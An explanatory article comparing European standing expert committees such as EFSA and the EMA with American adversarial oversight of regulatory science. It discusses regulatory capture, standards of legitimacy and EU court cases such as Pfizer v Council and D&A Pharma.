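# Expert advisory bodies in regulation: standing committees and adversarial oversight

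## What expert advisory bodies do and the two ways of checking them

An expert advisory body is a group of specialists, most of them from outside government, who advise a ministry or agency on questions its own staff cannot settle alone. These questions include which vaccines children should get, how often adults need cancer screening and whether a pesticide may stay on sale. Some bodies meet for a single question and disband. Others, called standing expert committees, are permanent, and their appointed members give a regulator opinions on a whole class of questions. Most bodies can only advise the regulator, which makes the decision itself.

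A regulator who depends on outside experts can also go wrong because of them, so someone has to check the experts. European governments have mostly left the checking to deliberation inside standing committees, whose members argue until they reach an opinion that nearly all of them can accept. American agencies use committees too, but their decisions afterwards have to survive adversarial oversight: opposed parties attack the regulator's evidence and reasons before the public, legislators or judges. (The phrase has nothing to do with the adversarial testing of AI models, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour.)

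### What regulators want from experts

The most obvious reason for having committees is that agencies lack knowledge. David Michaels, a former head of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, told Bloomberg Law for *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* that committees bring in expertise an agency does not otherwise have, and that they are "virtually free". Some members get about $200 for a day of meetings, and others get only their travel costs. Some of the expertise is practical knowledge of how an industry works. One US committee, for example, existed so that lithium battery sellers and aircraft makers could talk to each other.

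Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, thinks experts contribute judgement more than knowledge. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff 2005) argues that governments mostly ask questions that no single discipline can answer alone. Whether a weedkiller is safe as farmers really use it, for example, is a question for toxicologists, epidemiologists, chemists and people who know farms. Answering it takes judgement, the ability to weigh mixed and incomplete evidence and give a balanced opinion on it. This makes oversight harder, because while peers can catch a scientist who gets a fact wrong, it is much less clear who can hold an expert to account for a poor judgement on a matter where competent people differ.

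### Why the answers mix fact and policy

Regulatory science is scientific work produced or assessed to support a regulatory decision, under legal deadlines and political pressure. Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993) contrasts it with the research science of universities. The two columns below condense her comparison. They describe ideal types, and she warns that real work seldom fits neatly into either.

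| | Regulatory science | Research science |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Truths relevant to policy | Original and significant truths |
| Producers | Government and industry | Universities |
| Typical product | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
| Time | Statutory timetables, political pressure | Open-ended |
| Choices over doubtful evidence | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or wait for more |
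| Answerable to | Congress, courts, media | Professional peers |
| Test of quality | Approved protocols, agency guidelines, legal tests of sufficiency | Methods that peers accept, statistical significance |

The row on choices probably matters most. A university researcher with ambiguous data can wait, but a regulator who waits is in effect deciding to keep the present rule in force.

American cancer policy in the 1970s shows how policy choices affect risk estimates. Regulators had to estimate what a chemical does to people at low doses from tests on animals at high doses. As Jasanoff recounts, they assumed that no dose is safe, that risk falls in proportion to dose, and that humans resemble the most sensitive test animal. In an invented example, a chemical gives tumours to an extra 10 per cent of animals at 100 units a day, and people take in 0.1 unit a day. If risk is proportional to dose,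 the extra risk to a person is 10 per cent × 0.1/100, or one in 10,000, which means 20,000 cancers in a population of 200 million. If the body can cope with anything below 1 unit, there are no extra cancers. No ordinary animal test could show which assumption is right, because an effect that small would be undetectable in any group of animals a laboratory could afford to keep.

So whoever picks the line also chooses whether to risk a false alarm that takes a harmless product off the market (a Type I error in statistics) or a miss that leaves a dangerous one on it (a Type II error). Toxicologists can narrow that choice with better data on how the chemical works, but they have no special authority over how cautious a country should be.

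The standard remedy is to separate risk assessment, which estimates how large a danger is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US National Academies, drew this line in a 1983 report, treating assessment as purely technical and leaving economic and social considerations to management. Jasanoff points out that the Council's background studies had also found value judgements inside risk assessment. Partly for that reason, the Council advised against handing all assessment to one central scientific body and wanted each agency to keep its own, in line with its statute. The division is still useful for making an agency explain its reasoning, but it is wrong as a description of what experts do. Jasanoff's *Expertise and Regulatory Science* goes further and argues that advisers and officials draw the boundary between science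 and policy while giving and taking advice, not beforehand.

Who gets to draw this line can become a political fight. In August 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed that agencies send scientific documents with large policy consequences to formal outside peer review under its supervision, by one estimate 200 or more drafts a year. It justified the proposal by pointing to universities, where other specialists review a study before anyone relies on it. About two-thirds of the 187 written comments were critical. One complaint was that the draft named agency funding, but not company funding, as a potential conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that could influence an expert's judgement or reasonably appear to. In April 2004 the Office removed this unequal treatment and gave agencies more latitude, but kept the central idea. Jasanoff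 interprets the episode as a shift of power from the agencies to the White House, presented as quality control. She had filed a comment against the proposal, so this is a participant's interpretation, though the list of objections does not depend on it.

### Brickman's contrast between America and Europe

Fights of this kind were for a long time much louder in Washington than in European capitals. Ronald Brickman, in *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* (1984), attributed the difference to political institutions and hardly at all to science.

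He begins with what the United States and Europe had in common. In both places, governments depended on science that could not give firm answers, the values at stake were nearly irreconcilable, and powerful groups opposed each other. These shared conditions cannot explain why American disputes over chemicals became public battles between scientists while European ones mostly did not.

Officials everywhere need people to accept their decisions, and Brickman lists three ways to achieve this. The first is hierarchy, where people accept a ruling because of the office that issued it. The second is cooptation, where officials involve the affected parties in making the decision. The third is science. American officials had little of the first two. Congress wrote detailed statutes and kept amending them, courts reviewed rules closely, the Office of Management and Budget had begun to review them as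 well, and private interests could appeal to all of these institutions. Because no official had enough authority to settle a matter, agencies turned to science for independent support. They built large research programmes, hired technical specialists and consultants, and attached elaborate scientific documentation to their rules.

The same arrangement then gave opponents the means to undermine that support. Brickman wrote that American institutions "both place science on a pedestal and work to knock it off". The Administrative Procedure Act and the Freedom of Information Act let any citizen or group find out what an agency planned and put objections on the record. A party that lost one challenge could try again through petitions, hearings, lobbying, litigation or the press. Once an agency had based a rule on its science, the natural line of attack was to find each unproven assumption in that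 science and hire scientists to point it out.

European officials relied less on science because they had the other two sources of support. Parliaments were less involved in drafting and overseeing regulation, courts intervened only occasionally, and cabinets with majorities protected the civil service, to which the public usually deferred. Interest groups put most of their effort into consultation, especially in standing advisory committees where they sat alongside scientists. Members who wanted to keep their influence had a reason to compromise so that the committee could keep working, and they could gloss over scientific uncertainty to reach a deal. For a food additive or pesticide, the manufacturer supplied the data, officials checked that it followed the guidelines, a rapporteur wrote a report, and the committee made a recommendation at its next full session. Brickman says this process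 took a few months, compared with years of analysis and thousands of hours of work in the United States.

Brickman gives a short, persuasive explanation of why science became a source of conflict in regulation in the United States but a routine part of it in Europe. He writes only about toxic chemicals, treats Europe nearly as a single system, and illustrates his argument more than he tests it. He also does not ask which side made the right decisions about the chemicals.

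### Two simplifications

People often shorten the contrast to elite committees in Europe against open contest in America, which misleads about both.

The European committees Brickman describes were more like bargaining forums that included scientists than a scientific elite. In his examples, the French Higher Council on Public Hygiene, which advised on food additives, and the German committee on hazardous substances at work drew members from affected private interests as well as from universities and laboratories. In Britain, a tripartite commission headed the whole worker health and safety programme. Jasanoff finds that Germans design a committee to represent the interested groups in society, often with its membership set by legislation, while the British trust individuals with a record of public service. The term "elite" better suits later European panels, such as the AI Act's Scientific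 Panel, whose members sit as independent scientists and declare their interests. By Brickman's logic, one would expect such panels to appear once deference to officials weakened, because officials would then need science to give them the authority that their rank once had.

The United States has one of the world's largest advisory systems. Congress formalized it in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees to work in public and to balance the views of their members. Bloomberg Law counted about 1,000 federal committees, more than 580 of them created by Congress. The system is shrinking. About 160 committees ended in the fiscal year to September 2025, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. Other counts differ with the definition and the period. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports 77 closures in 2025 at the health department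 alone, more than a quarter of its boards. WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count of 150 closures at the science agencies in 2025.

Some American committees had a more purely scientific membership than their counterparts. Jasanoff reports that the scientific community vigorously rejected a proposal to seat designated representatives of industry and environmental groups on the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board. Such a board is meant to certify that the agency's science is sound, and open political ties would have made its certification less credible. The lasting difference between the two systems is in what happens after a committee gives its advice.

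### Three standards of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) distinguishes three standards of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens took part and whether the government responded to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open the process was. Output legitimacy depends on whether the policy works. Political scientists had long used only input and output, until Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued for adding throughput.

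Input and output can partly substitute for each other. People may accept having no say if the results are good, or accept poor results if they voted for the policy. According to Schmidt and Wood, even a faultless process cannot make up for bad results or for excluding people, but a bad process can discredit an otherwise sound decision. The four procedural virtues can also conflict. For example, a body may invite more stakeholders and find that most of the new ones come from business.

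Schmidt and Wood wrote about the European Union's many layers of government, but the standards also apply to science advice. A closed committee of specialists has almost no input legitimacy, so its legitimacy depends on the quality of its results. For many chemicals, nobody will know the results for decades, if ever, so the public judges the procedure instead. That may be why arguments about expert bodies so often turn into arguments about who the members were and who paid them.

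### Capture

A public body is captured when its decisions consistently favour the interests of those it regulates over the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) add that the industry must have intended this result and acted to bring it about. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Few accusations meet this standard. The closest American case they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry into air transport, but they say that even there the industry's causal role is hard to prove.

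Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. Under weak capture, which they suspect is fairly common, regulation still does some good, but less than it could. They also classify capture by its effects. The economist George Stigler and others of his time worried about capture that creates entry barriers, rules that protect established firms from new rivals. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced to save themselves money. Cultural capture can lead to either result, because officials who deal with an industry every day come to share its assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing.

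Expert bodies are especially vulnerable to informational capture, which results from dependence on the industry for data, access or expertise and requires no bribery or bad faith. The European licensing committees Brickman describes met the conditions for it, since they relied on the manufacturer's data and had little independent testing. An agency that sees only what the company happened to measure may favor the company for years without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because their definition requires intent. Their definition helps prevent loose accusations, but a wider one that doesn't require intent is more useful for advisory bodies, because the harm to the public is the same and the remedy, other sources of data, does not depend on anyone's motives.

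Disagreement among experts does not show whether a panel has been captured. Jasanoff notes that molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may honestly differ over what makes an experiment adequately controlled. A panel dominated by one discipline can look captured when its members are only applying their training.

### The case for each model

The argument for insulated committees is competence. Jasanoff observes that scientific reviewers ask an agency much the same questions as judges do. Both ask whether the analysis is balanced, whether it covers the relevant data and whether the conclusions follow, but scientists are better equipped to assess the answers. She also expects people who negotiate over contested evidence to converge on a shared reading, while people with a stake in winning have every reason to attack each other's claims. And because a sceptic can nearly always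 ask for one more study, it helps to have a respected body that can declare the evidence good enough to act on. Jasanoff's position is still somewhere between the two models, because she wants scientists to keep a separate institutional role but also to discuss policy with the agency and hear outsiders.

The members can share a blind spot that nobody outside has the information or the standing to find. Jasanoff sees this in Britain's handling of mad cow disease, where a narrow group of well-intentioned experts misjudged a problem too complex for them. German committees have a related problem because they give every recognised viewpoint a seat, which leaves no room for citizens with other views. Brickman complains that the public cannot tell how much of a negotiated opinion came from science and how much from bargaining.

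In an open contest, an opponent with money or health at stake will read the appendix that a busy committee member skims. Brickman credits the American system with producing more information, refining the methods of analysis, trying publicly to separate facts from values, and guarding against anyone gaining power by monopolising knowledge. Open contest also doesn't require citizens to believe that the experts are wise or honest, as long as opponents are free to examine their work.

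Hostile scrutiny can discredit good evidence as well as bad, because regulatory science always contains unproven assumptions and a lawyer can make any of them sound fatal. Adversarial challenges expose flaws, but someone still has to decide which ones matter, and the final decision often falls to a judge without scientific training. This takes years, which benefits whoever profits from the existing rule. Although the process is open to everyone, it tends to favour those who can afford scientists and lawyers, usually industry, though environmental groups have also used it.

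A good deal therefore depends on facts: how often closed committees hide errors, how often open contest manufactures doubt, and how much each costs.

### What the evidence can show

Accuracy is the hardest thing to measure because the true size of a risk often stays unknown, so researchers have used several indirect methods.

Formal models start from assumptions about what advocates, investigators and officials want and know, and derive how they would behave. A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and reveal a condition that everyone had overlooked, but it cannot show that the condition holds in any actual agency. Carpenter and Moss blame simplified models, whose assumptions almost guarantee that firms capture their regulators, for much of the careless talk about capture and for the habit of treating deregulation as the only cure.

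In a laboratory experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to an adversarial procedure or an inquisitorial one, in which the decision-maker rather than the parties directs the search for evidence. Any systematic difference in the outcome then comes from the procedure. But volunteers who spend an hour on an invented case lack the career stakes and long acquaintance with the industry that worry people about real committees.

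Case studies, such as a four-country study of carcinogens, can trace how a decision came about, but they don't show how often the same thing happens, and the author chooses the cases. Jasanoff bases her preference for negotiation on four American disputes. In one, she takes the lack of later opposition as a sign of success, but this is evidence that people accepted the decision, not that it was right. Single documents are weaker evidence still. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome.

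Statistics can show how often something happens but leave its causes open. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. When large textile firms that already complied with the US cotton dust standard stopped asking for changes to it, the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the rule now kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia or public support for the rule would explain the silence equally well. Studies of committee votes have a similar problem. A member with ties to a company may favour its product because of those ties, or the company may have hired someone who already thought well of such products.

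Official inquiries can often obtain papers and testimony that no academic will see, which makes them the best source on what advisers knew and when. But governments usually order inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the record leaves out committees that got a hard question right or whose mistakes went unnoticed. Investigators also know the outcome before they start reading the minutes.

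## European procedure: standing committees from question to decision

When the European Union created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) after the BSE crisis, it set up panels of independent experts rather than the mixed committees of scientists and interest groups that Brickman described. Most panel members are academics who keep their university jobs, and EFSA's staff help them gather and analyse the evidence. Allegra (2026), in *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions*, cites the researcher Pierre-Benoît Joly's explanation that the designers thought the "best scientists", rather than specialists in regulatory science, would win back public confidence.

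The panels only assess risks. The European Commission, the Union's executive, decides what to do about those risks, and representatives of the national governments vote on its proposals.

### Choosing the experts

EFSA has 11 panels, each responsible for a subject such as food additives, genetically modified organisms or animal health. A Scientific Committee, made up of the panel chairs and a few other scientists, keeps the panels' methods consistent and takes questions that no single panel covers. The rules come from the General Food Law, a 2002 regulation that the EU has often amended. The current text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

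Panel members serve renewable five-year terms, and EFSA fills all the panels in one round. The latest round took 17 months. According to Kriz (2024), in *EFSA Panel Renewal 2024-2029*, the call for experts ran from February to April 2023 and drew 1,529 applications. Staff evaluated them until July and spent the rest of the year on declarations of interest. The Management Board appointed the members in March 2024, for terms starting that July. There were 180 successful candidates, about one for every eight or nine applications (Food Safety Magazine, *EFSA appoints 180 new experts to scientific panels for 5-year term*).

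EFSA's executive director draws up a list with at least twice as many names as there are seats, and the board chooses from it. The board has to consider scientific expertise, independence and the mix of disciplines that each panel needs. Where candidates are equally expert, it must spread the seats across as many countries as it can. The board is a political body in which every member state has a seat, the Commission and the European Parliament have two each, and consumer, environmental, farming and industry organisations have one each. These organisations therefore have a small say in choosing panel members, but they don't vote on the panels' conclusions.

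Panel members declare their interests in writing every year, and at each meeting they declare any that bear on the agenda. EFSA publishes these declarations. It sets out which ties disqualify someone in its own independence policy, and critics have long disputed those criteria.

### From question to opinion

Work on an opinion usually starts with a mandate, a formal request that sets out the question. The Commission can ask about anything within EFSA's field, and some laws oblige it to ask. The Parliament and the member states may also send requests, and EFSA can take up a question on its own initiative. If a request is unclear or repeats an earlier one, EFSA may refuse it or propose changes, but it has to give its reasons and publish them. The wording of the question limits what the panel considers. If the Commission asks whether an additive is safe at a certain dose, the panel will not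 discuss whether anyone needs it.

The draft normally comes from a working group, which can include outside specialists as well as panel members. EFSA's staff or a national scientific organisation may do the preparatory work. For pesticides, the authorities of one member state, called the rapporteur, write the first assessment, and EFSA then organises a review by experts from the other states. Commission officials may attend panel meetings and may clarify points if members invite them to, but the law forbids them to try to influence the discussion.

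The panel adopts its opinion by a majority of its members. Members who disagree can have a minority opinion recorded, which EFSA must publish. EFSA also publishes agendas, attendance lists and minutes.

### Who pays for the studies, and what changed in 2019

A company that wants to sell a new additive or pesticide has to show that the product is safe, so it commissions and pays for most of the studies that the panel reads. The EU budget funds EFSA itself, but even a panel with no conflicts of interest is open to informational capture. The most obvious danger is that the company chooses which studies to submit. If it runs five and submits only the four that went well, a panel that doesn't know about the fifth has no reason to ask for it.

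The Transparency Regulation of 2019, which has applied since 2021, addresses this problem. It was partly a response to the quarrel over glyphosate. A company must now notify EFSA of every study it commissions to support an application, giving the title, scope, laboratory and dates. Laboratories in the Union must notify the same studies separately, so EFSA can compare the two lists. If an application omits a notified study, or relies on one that nobody notified, EFSA treats it as invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can resubmit it with the missing material, but EFSA waits six months before it starts checking the new version. In the example above, EFSA would know about the fifth study, and leaving it out would delay the assessment by six months. Laboratories outside the Union have to notify studies only where an agreement with their country provides for it, so EFSA cannot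 always compare lists.

The reform also requires EFSA to publish a non-confidential version of each application, together with the supporting studies, once it has accepted the application as valid. A company can request confidentiality only for a short list of items, such as its production process or sources of supply, and has to show that publication would significantly harm its interests. It cannot use the exceptions for production methods and composition to withhold information relevant to safety. After publication, EFSA asks the public whether other data exist. When a company seeks to renew an approval, EFSA also consults the public earlier, on the design of the studies the company plans to run. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission may ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify the evidence.

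The company still chooses and pays the laboratory, and a register cannot show that a study was badly designed. But outsiders, such as environmental groups and rival firms, can now check the toxicology while the panel is still deliberating, which adds some open contest to a committee system. How much this improves the panel's opinions depends on whether anyone outside industry has the time and money to read thousands of pages.

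### The governments' vote

After EFSA delivers its opinion, the Commission drafts a measure, for example to approve a substance or set a limit. It may weigh factors the panel did not, such as economic effects or whether a rule is workable. It must then put most such drafts to a committee of national representatives, which for food is the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed. Its members vote for their governments, so it is not a standing expert committee despite its name.

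A draft passes with a qualified majority, which is at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. If the committee approves, the Commission adopts the measure. If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee, to which governments usually send more senior people.

Often there is no qualified majority for or against a draft. If 17 governments representing 60 per cent of the population vote in favour and the other ten abstain, the draft has enough states but not enough people. On a matter of health or safety, the Commission must then amend the draft or take it to the appeal committee. If the appeal committee is also deadlocked, the Commission may adopt the measure alone. This has happened repeatedly with genetically modified crops, and with glyphosate in 2023. The rule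 lets a government abstain on an unpopular product, see it approved anyway and blame the Commission. The Commission can in turn point to EFSA, so it can be hard for citizens to tell who was responsible.

### Pfizer v Council: when politicians reject the advice

A scientific committee's opinion does not normally bind the Commission or the Council, which consists of national ministers. The leading case on what they must do to depart from an opinion predates EFSA. In the 1990s farmers gave pigs and poultry small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Closely related drugs might then stop working in hospital patients whose infections few other medicines could treat.

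Denmark banned virginiamycin as a feed additive in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the Commission, which consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. In July the committee advised that this use posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It had seen no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to human gut bacteria and so threatened medical treatment in people. In December the Council banned virginiamycin anyway, along with three other antibiotics.

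The Council relied on the precautionary principle, which allows EU institutions to act against a risk before science has established how real or serious it is. It did not claim to have proof of a link between these antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans. Times Higher Education reported that nobody had yet proved one, but that the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop the practice, immediately or gradually. The Council also chose not to wait for more advice. *Precautionary Principle*, an article in the German Law Journal, reports that another EU scientific committee had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance, which was due to report in mid-1999.

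Pfizer sued, supported by two Spanish livestock associations. The Court of First Instance ruled in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), usually known in English as *Pfizer v Council*. According to UNEP's summary, Pfizer argued among other things that the Council had made errors in assessing and managing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle, and the court rejected all its claims.

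The judges did set conditions, however. Before it acts, an institution must obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. It does not need full proof of a risk, but it cannot act on a purely hypothetical one. If it rejects an expert committee's opinion, it must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion. It can rely, for example, on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of similar weight. The judges found that the Council had met this test because it had used parts of the committee's analysis together with reports from other expert bodies. They also explained that such opinions are only advisory because scientists have no democratic mandate, and expertise alone does not entitle them to exercise public authority.

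In a parallel case, Alpharma challenged the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the antibiotics, and also lost. The Council had withdrawn the drug's authorisation without first getting the competent committee's opinion, which the institutions may do only exceptionally, according to the headnotes on vLex.

The *Pfizer* test restricts ministers' reasons for rejecting an expert opinion more than it restricts the conclusions they can reach. They cannot reject an opinion just because it is unpopular, but they can if another respectable scientific report contradicts it, and on a disputed subject there often is one. Ministers can probably also be stricter than the experts more easily than they can be more lenient, because the precautionary principle only supports departures towards greater caution.

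### D&A Pharma: who may sit on an expert group

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gets most of its income from drug company fees, and national governments nominate most members of its main committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. A committee member acting as rapporteur leads the assessment of each application. For specialist questions, the committee can consult a scientific advisory group, a standing panel for one field of medicine. Each group has 12 core members, who serve for three years, and can add other experts for a particular meeting. If a field has no standing group, the committee convenes an ad hoc one.

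A company that receives a negative opinion from the EMA has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The committee then appoints a new rapporteur and re-examines the points the company has raised, using only the data it already had. The General Food Law does not provide a similar re-examination of an EFSA panel's opinion. In medicines, too, the Commission makes the final decision.

In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a re-examination of this kind. The French company D&A Pharma wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the committee gave a negative opinion in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination and wanted the committee to consult the standing advisory group on psychiatry. The committee instead convened an ad hoc group, dissolved it after the company complained of irregularities, and convened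 a second one. After another negative opinion, the Commission refused authorisation in July 2020.

The company objected to two members of the second ad hoc group. One advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular products. The other was principal investigator in a trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence. The General Court, as the Court of First Instance is now called, found no conflict of interest. It reasoned that AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for those who wanted to stop, so the two products were not rivals. It added that neither expert had led the group, that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, and that the company had not shown that either expert had said or done anything biased.

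The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning in March 2024. The EMA must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A company does not need to prove that an expert was actually biased, which it could hardly do because the group's deliberations are confidential. Adopting an opinion collectively does not remove the doubt, since any member may influence the others, even one without a leading role. The judges also found the General Court's view of competition too narrow, because a doctor might switch a patient from one product to the other during treatment. Someone running a company-sponsored trial of a rival product cannot sit on the group, because the sponsor could gain a great deal if the EMA rejected the competing product.

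This part of the ruling attracted attention, but the judges annulled the Commission's decision because the committee had consulted an ad hoc group instead of the standing group on psychiatry, the field that covers alcohol dependence. In its published guidelines, the EMA had promised that the committee would consult the standing group for a field whenever a company asked in good time and gave reasons. The EMA said an ad hoc group would suit its questions better. The judges rejected this explanation because, under the guidelines, the committee chooses the type of group before it settles the questions. A standing group also offers continuity and a balance of schools of thought, and it can add experts if it needs more specialised knowledge.

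An official who picks the experts after writing the questions can influence the answers without pressuring anyone, which is a good argument for standing expert committees in general.

A commentary on Lexis+ expects the ruling to cause problems, above all in rare diseases, where there are few qualified experts and most of them do advisory or trial work for drug companies. An earlier judgment limits these problems. In June 2023, as IEU Monitoring (2023) reported, the Court of Justice held that the General Court had been wrong to treat experts from a university hospital as if they were drug company employees. Working at an institution that has dealings with industry is therefore not the same as having a personal stake in a rival product. The principle may also matter outside medicine. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) cited *D&A Pharma* in a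 warning about the AI Act's panel.

### How far the checks reach

European judges review an agency's procedure more closely than its scientific judgments. On a scientific point, such as which field of medicine a drug belongs to, they check only whether the agency made an assessment and whether it committed a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. During its appeal, D&A Pharma tried to submit a doctoral thesis on whether the active substance in Hopveus works, but the Court of Justice refused to admit it because appeals are not for introducing new evidence. The company won without any judge deciding whether the drug helps patients. The Court also declined to order the EMA to convene the psychiatry group.

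A company usually cannot sue over the expert opinion itself. The General Court dismissed D&A Pharma's claim against the EMA because the decision was the Commission's, but it examined the EMA's procedure because the Commission had relied on it. Judges mostly hear from parties who think the experts were too strict. A company can challenge the refusal of its own application, but a consumer who thinks a panel was too lenient usually cannot get a case heard, because EU law requires people to show that a decision concerns them individually. Environmental organisations can partly avoid this requirement by asking an institution to review certain decisions and going to court if it refuses.

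Anyone in the Union can also request documents from EFSA under the general rules on public access. If EFSA refuses, the applicant can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman can criticise an agency and recommend changes but cannot overturn a decision. These routes help outsiders find out what a committee did, but they offer little protection against a shared blind spot because they do not oblige anyone to redo the science.

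### The debate over fragmented advice

Besides EFSA and the EMA, the Union has scientific bodies that deal with chemicals, infectious diseases and the environment. Allegra, who has worked at the Commission, considers the system fragmented and argues that the bodies' narrow remits prevent them from answering questions that cut across several fields. The Covid-19 pandemic strengthened this complaint. In 2021 the Commission acknowledged that differences in advice between member states had left the evidence "patchy, sometimes contradictory and often confusing".

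The Commission had already tried to fill the gap with a single person, the biologist Anne Glover, who served as chief scientific adviser to its president from 2012 to 2014 with few resources. *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Europe* (Wilsdon and Doubleday, 2015) describes the public fight over her post. Greenpeace and other campaign groups wrote that the post gave one person too much influence, while 40 scientific organisations and 773 individuals signed a letter defending it. The next president, Jean-Claude Juncker, let the post lapse.

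Its replacement, the Scientific Advice Mechanism, began in 2015 and again uses a committee. Europe's science academies review the evidence, and a group of up to seven advisers, who work 20 to 40 days a year, writes a shorter opinion with recommendations. A small team of Commission officials supports them. Wilsdon and Doubleday asked at the start whether the group would be free to enter controversies or could only answer the Commission's questions. The group and the Commission agree on the scope of each question together, so the group has less freedom than EFSA, which can start an inquiry on its own.

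Since 2022 the Commission has talked less about individual bodies and more about "ecosystems", meaning all the organisations and networks that bring science into policy, including those in the member states. Allegra supports this shift and wants more cross-sector advice, better funding and closer integration. He makes a reasonable case that there are gaps, but his article is a history of institutions and does not test whether closer integration improves advice.

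Separate bodies can also notice what another has missed. The current food law makes some use of this by requiring EFSA to look out for conflicts between its opinions and those of similar bodies, share its data with them and try to resolve the disagreement. If they cannot agree, they must publish a joint report explaining where they differ and why. A single merged agency would have no counterpart to write such a report with, and outsiders might never learn that the experts disagreed.

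## American procedure: notice, hearing and court review

The law gives people stronger tools for challenging an American agency's experts than for challenging an EFSA panel. Companies, unions and campaign groups can make the agency answer their objections in writing before a rule becomes final, and can then ask a court to decide whether the answer was good enough. Most of these rights come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Later statutes added duties for particular agencies, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on chemicals in workplace air.

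### Where opponents can attack a rule

| Stage | Who may intervene | What the agency must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Anyone may petition for a rule | Publish the proposal, its legal basis and the data behind it | Judges can send the rule back |
| Public comment | Anyone | Answer every significant comment | Judges can send the rule back |
| Advisory committee | Members; the public may attend and submit statements | Consult where a statute says so | Opponents cite the ignored advice in court |
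| White House review | Office of Management and Budget, other departments, outsiders who ask for a meeting | Submit important rules, with costs and benefits | The Office holds or returns the draft |
| Congressional hearing | Members of Congress and their witnesses | Testify and hand over documents | Congress can cut funds, change the statute or cancel the rule |
| Lawsuit | Anyone the rule harms | Defend the rule on the evidence and reasons it gave at the time | Judges annul the rule or send it back |

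The order of consultation and review varies. An agency may consult an advisory committee before it proposes a rule, the White House normally reviews both the proposal and the final rule, and Congress can hold a hearing at any time.

Comment periods usually last one to three months. OSHA's *Vinyl Chloride* (2025), a proposal about respirators, gave the public about nine weeks and offered a hearing on request. An agency doesn't have to count comments as votes, and it may need only a sentence to answer ten thousand identical letters, but it must respond to any comment that would change the rule if it were right. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut air pollution that drifts across state lines. EPA had calculated the cuts for 23 states together. Commenters had asked whether the figures would still hold if some states dropped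 out, and five of the nine justices thought EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer. The four dissenters thought the comments had barely raised the point.

The public joins the rulemaking process late. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that much of the work behind a final rule comes before the proposal. By the time the agency issues the proposal, its staff have chosen a position and have an interest in defending it.

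White House review is harder for outsiders to follow. Since 1993 a presidential order has given the Office of Management and Budget 90 days to review an important draft rule, but reviews can run past the deadline. A witness from the campaign group OMB Watch told senators in 2012 that reviews of OSHA rules took from a few months to a few years, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*. The Office publishes a list of the outsiders it meets, but it can hold a draft for a long time without giving the kind of reasoned answer an agency owes commenters.

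Congress can overrule an agency's science directly. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban the sweetener saccharin under a law that barred any food additive shown to cause cancer in animals, and Congress passed a statute to stop the ban. Since 1996 a faster procedure has let Congress cancel a new rule by a simple majority in each house, if the president signs the resolution. The agency then needs new legislation to issue a substantially similar rule. In 2001 Congress used this power against an OSHA rule on repetitive-strain injuries that had taken about ten years to write.

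Lawsuits come from both sides. *Science and the Limits of Administrative Rule-Making* (Jasanoff, 1982) describes how environmental groups repeatedly sued EPA in the early 1970s for doing too little about pesticides suspected of causing cancer. In one case over DDT, the judges said that officials bore a heavy burden of explanation if they allowed continued use of a chemical known to cause cancer in laboratory animals.

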